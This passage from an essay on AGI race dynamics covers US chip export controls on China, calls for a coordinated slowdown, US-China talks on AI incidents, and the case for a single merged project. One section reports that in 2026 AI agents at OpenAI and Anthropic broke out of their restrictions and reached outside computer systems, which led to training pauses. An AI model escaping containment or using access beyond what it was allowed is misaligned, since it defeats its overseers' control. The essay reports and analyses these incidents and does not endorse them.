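Beijing has also limited imports because it wants Chinese companies to buy domestic processors. Financial Express reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Their combined peak speed would be about two fifths of Colossus 2's. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. Running at a fifth of peak speed, 10,000 H200s could do the estimated computation used to train Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in about 17 days, but they would need four years to train a model of Grok 4's size.

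The evidence that the controls slowed Chinese developers comes mostly from individual cases. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a new model after failing to train it on chips from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, and had gone back to NVIDIA's chips for training. These accounts suggest a delay of months for one model, but they do not provide an estimate for the whole country.

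The evidence that the controls redirected Chinese work is clearer. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that domestic chips were taking over the Chinese market by the time the first H200s arrived. US rules explain only part of this shift, because Beijing's own policy also contributed to it. If the domestic chips improve quickly, the controls may delay China now but leave it with a stronger chip industry later.

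### Delay to one country and delay to the world

Delaying one country does not necessarily delay the world's first prototype. Suppose an American laboratory would finish in 2029 and a Chinese one in 2030. Export controls that held the Chinese laboratory back until 2032 would not change the date of the first prototype. If the Chinese laboratory would have finished in 2028 and the controls delayed it by two years, the American laboratory would finish first, and the first prototype would arrive in 2029 instead of 2028.

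US companies currently have the strongest models and the largest clusters, so export controls on chips probably do little to directly delay the world's first prototype. They may even help American laboratories by leaving them more chips. But Chinese companies publish many of their models, and other developers learn from them. If a Chinese team lacks the chips to run an experiment, an American laboratory may miss an idea it needed. This loss is hard to measure, as is the loss from discoveries that companies keep secret.

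The controls also affect how hard the leader races. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that China is still close enough to believe it can catch up. A government that wants a slower race would have to leave its rival so far behind that the leader feels safe, or persuade both sides to slow down, and controls that only keep the rival close behind may do neither.

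### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some work in 2026 after AI agents broke out of their restrictions and gained access to outside computer systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release and held back its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

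In September OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models, this time for 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). It resumed on October 1 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI's two pauses total 25 days. Other work continued, so they probably delayed a prototype by less than that, and even a 25-day delay would be small compared with the years that remain in most forecasts.

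### Calls for a slower race

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asked in September for a deliberate slowdown to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh write that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported him, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The letter urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the companies that already lead.

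A slowdown that gained an extra year or two would affect the date of a prototype far more than OpenAI's 25 days, but so far nobody has agreed to one. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that his company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026).

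Zuckerberg's example carries little weight in Gan's model. When one laboratory slows down, its rivals slow down less than it does, so restraint by one company achieves much less than a rule for all of them. On September 29, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord sets no limit on speed, and Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before.

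US President Donald Trump has ruled out a binding limit on superintelligence, which his government abbreviates as "SI". At a summit in Shenzhen on November 19, he said his government opposed "anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

His government is nevertheless talking to China about accidents. In September the two countries agreed to a dialogue that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the work had begun and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The two governments are also setting up a channel to warn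 each other about serious incidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both would first have to make their companies report such incidents, then agree which were serious enough to pass on.

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). They still disagree over chips, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* says they are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. None of these agreements limits how fast either country may develop AI.

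### One shared project or several

Armstrong and his co-authors recommend encouraging teams to merge, which lowers the risk in most versions of their model. A merger could also produce a prototype sooner by combining the partners' knowledge and ending duplicated work. The usual precedent is the Manhattan Project, which the United States began in 1942. British scientists joined from late 1943, and the project tested the first nuclear bomb in July 1945.

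Rivalry between research groups may have held back Germany's wartime reactor research. In early 1945 Werner Heisenberg's group had 664 cubes of uranium, too few to sustain a chain reaction. Timothy Koeth and Miriam Hiebert wrote in *Physics Today* in 2019 that about 400 more existed elsewhere in Germany, where rival groups had competed for material. Together the cubes might have been enough, although Heisenberg would also have needed more heavy water.

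For AGI, this comparison is strongest if the parts already exist in different laboratories, as the cubes did, and much weaker if an idea is missing. The Manhattan Project's physicists had a calculation showing that a bomb was possible, so they knew roughly what they had to produce. They still worked on plutonium and several ways of separating uranium at once, because they could not tell which would succeed. The managers of a single AGI project would have to decide how much to spend on LLMs and how much on approaches like LeCun's or Sutskever's. If they chose badly, there would be no competitor to show that another approach worked better.

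The Manhattan Project also involved rivalry. Its founders feared Germany would build a bomb first, and this fear helped them obtain money and people on an enormous scale. A worldwide AGI project would have no such opponent. It would also need governments to replace the investors who now pay for research because they hope their own company will win.

An accident would also halt a single project more easily than several separate ones. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, NASA grounded its remaining shuttles for 32 months, and no American astronaut went to space during that time. When OpenAI stopped training in September 2026, Anthropic and Google could carry on. If all three had belonged to one project, a pause after an accident could have stopped the most advanced work everywhere.
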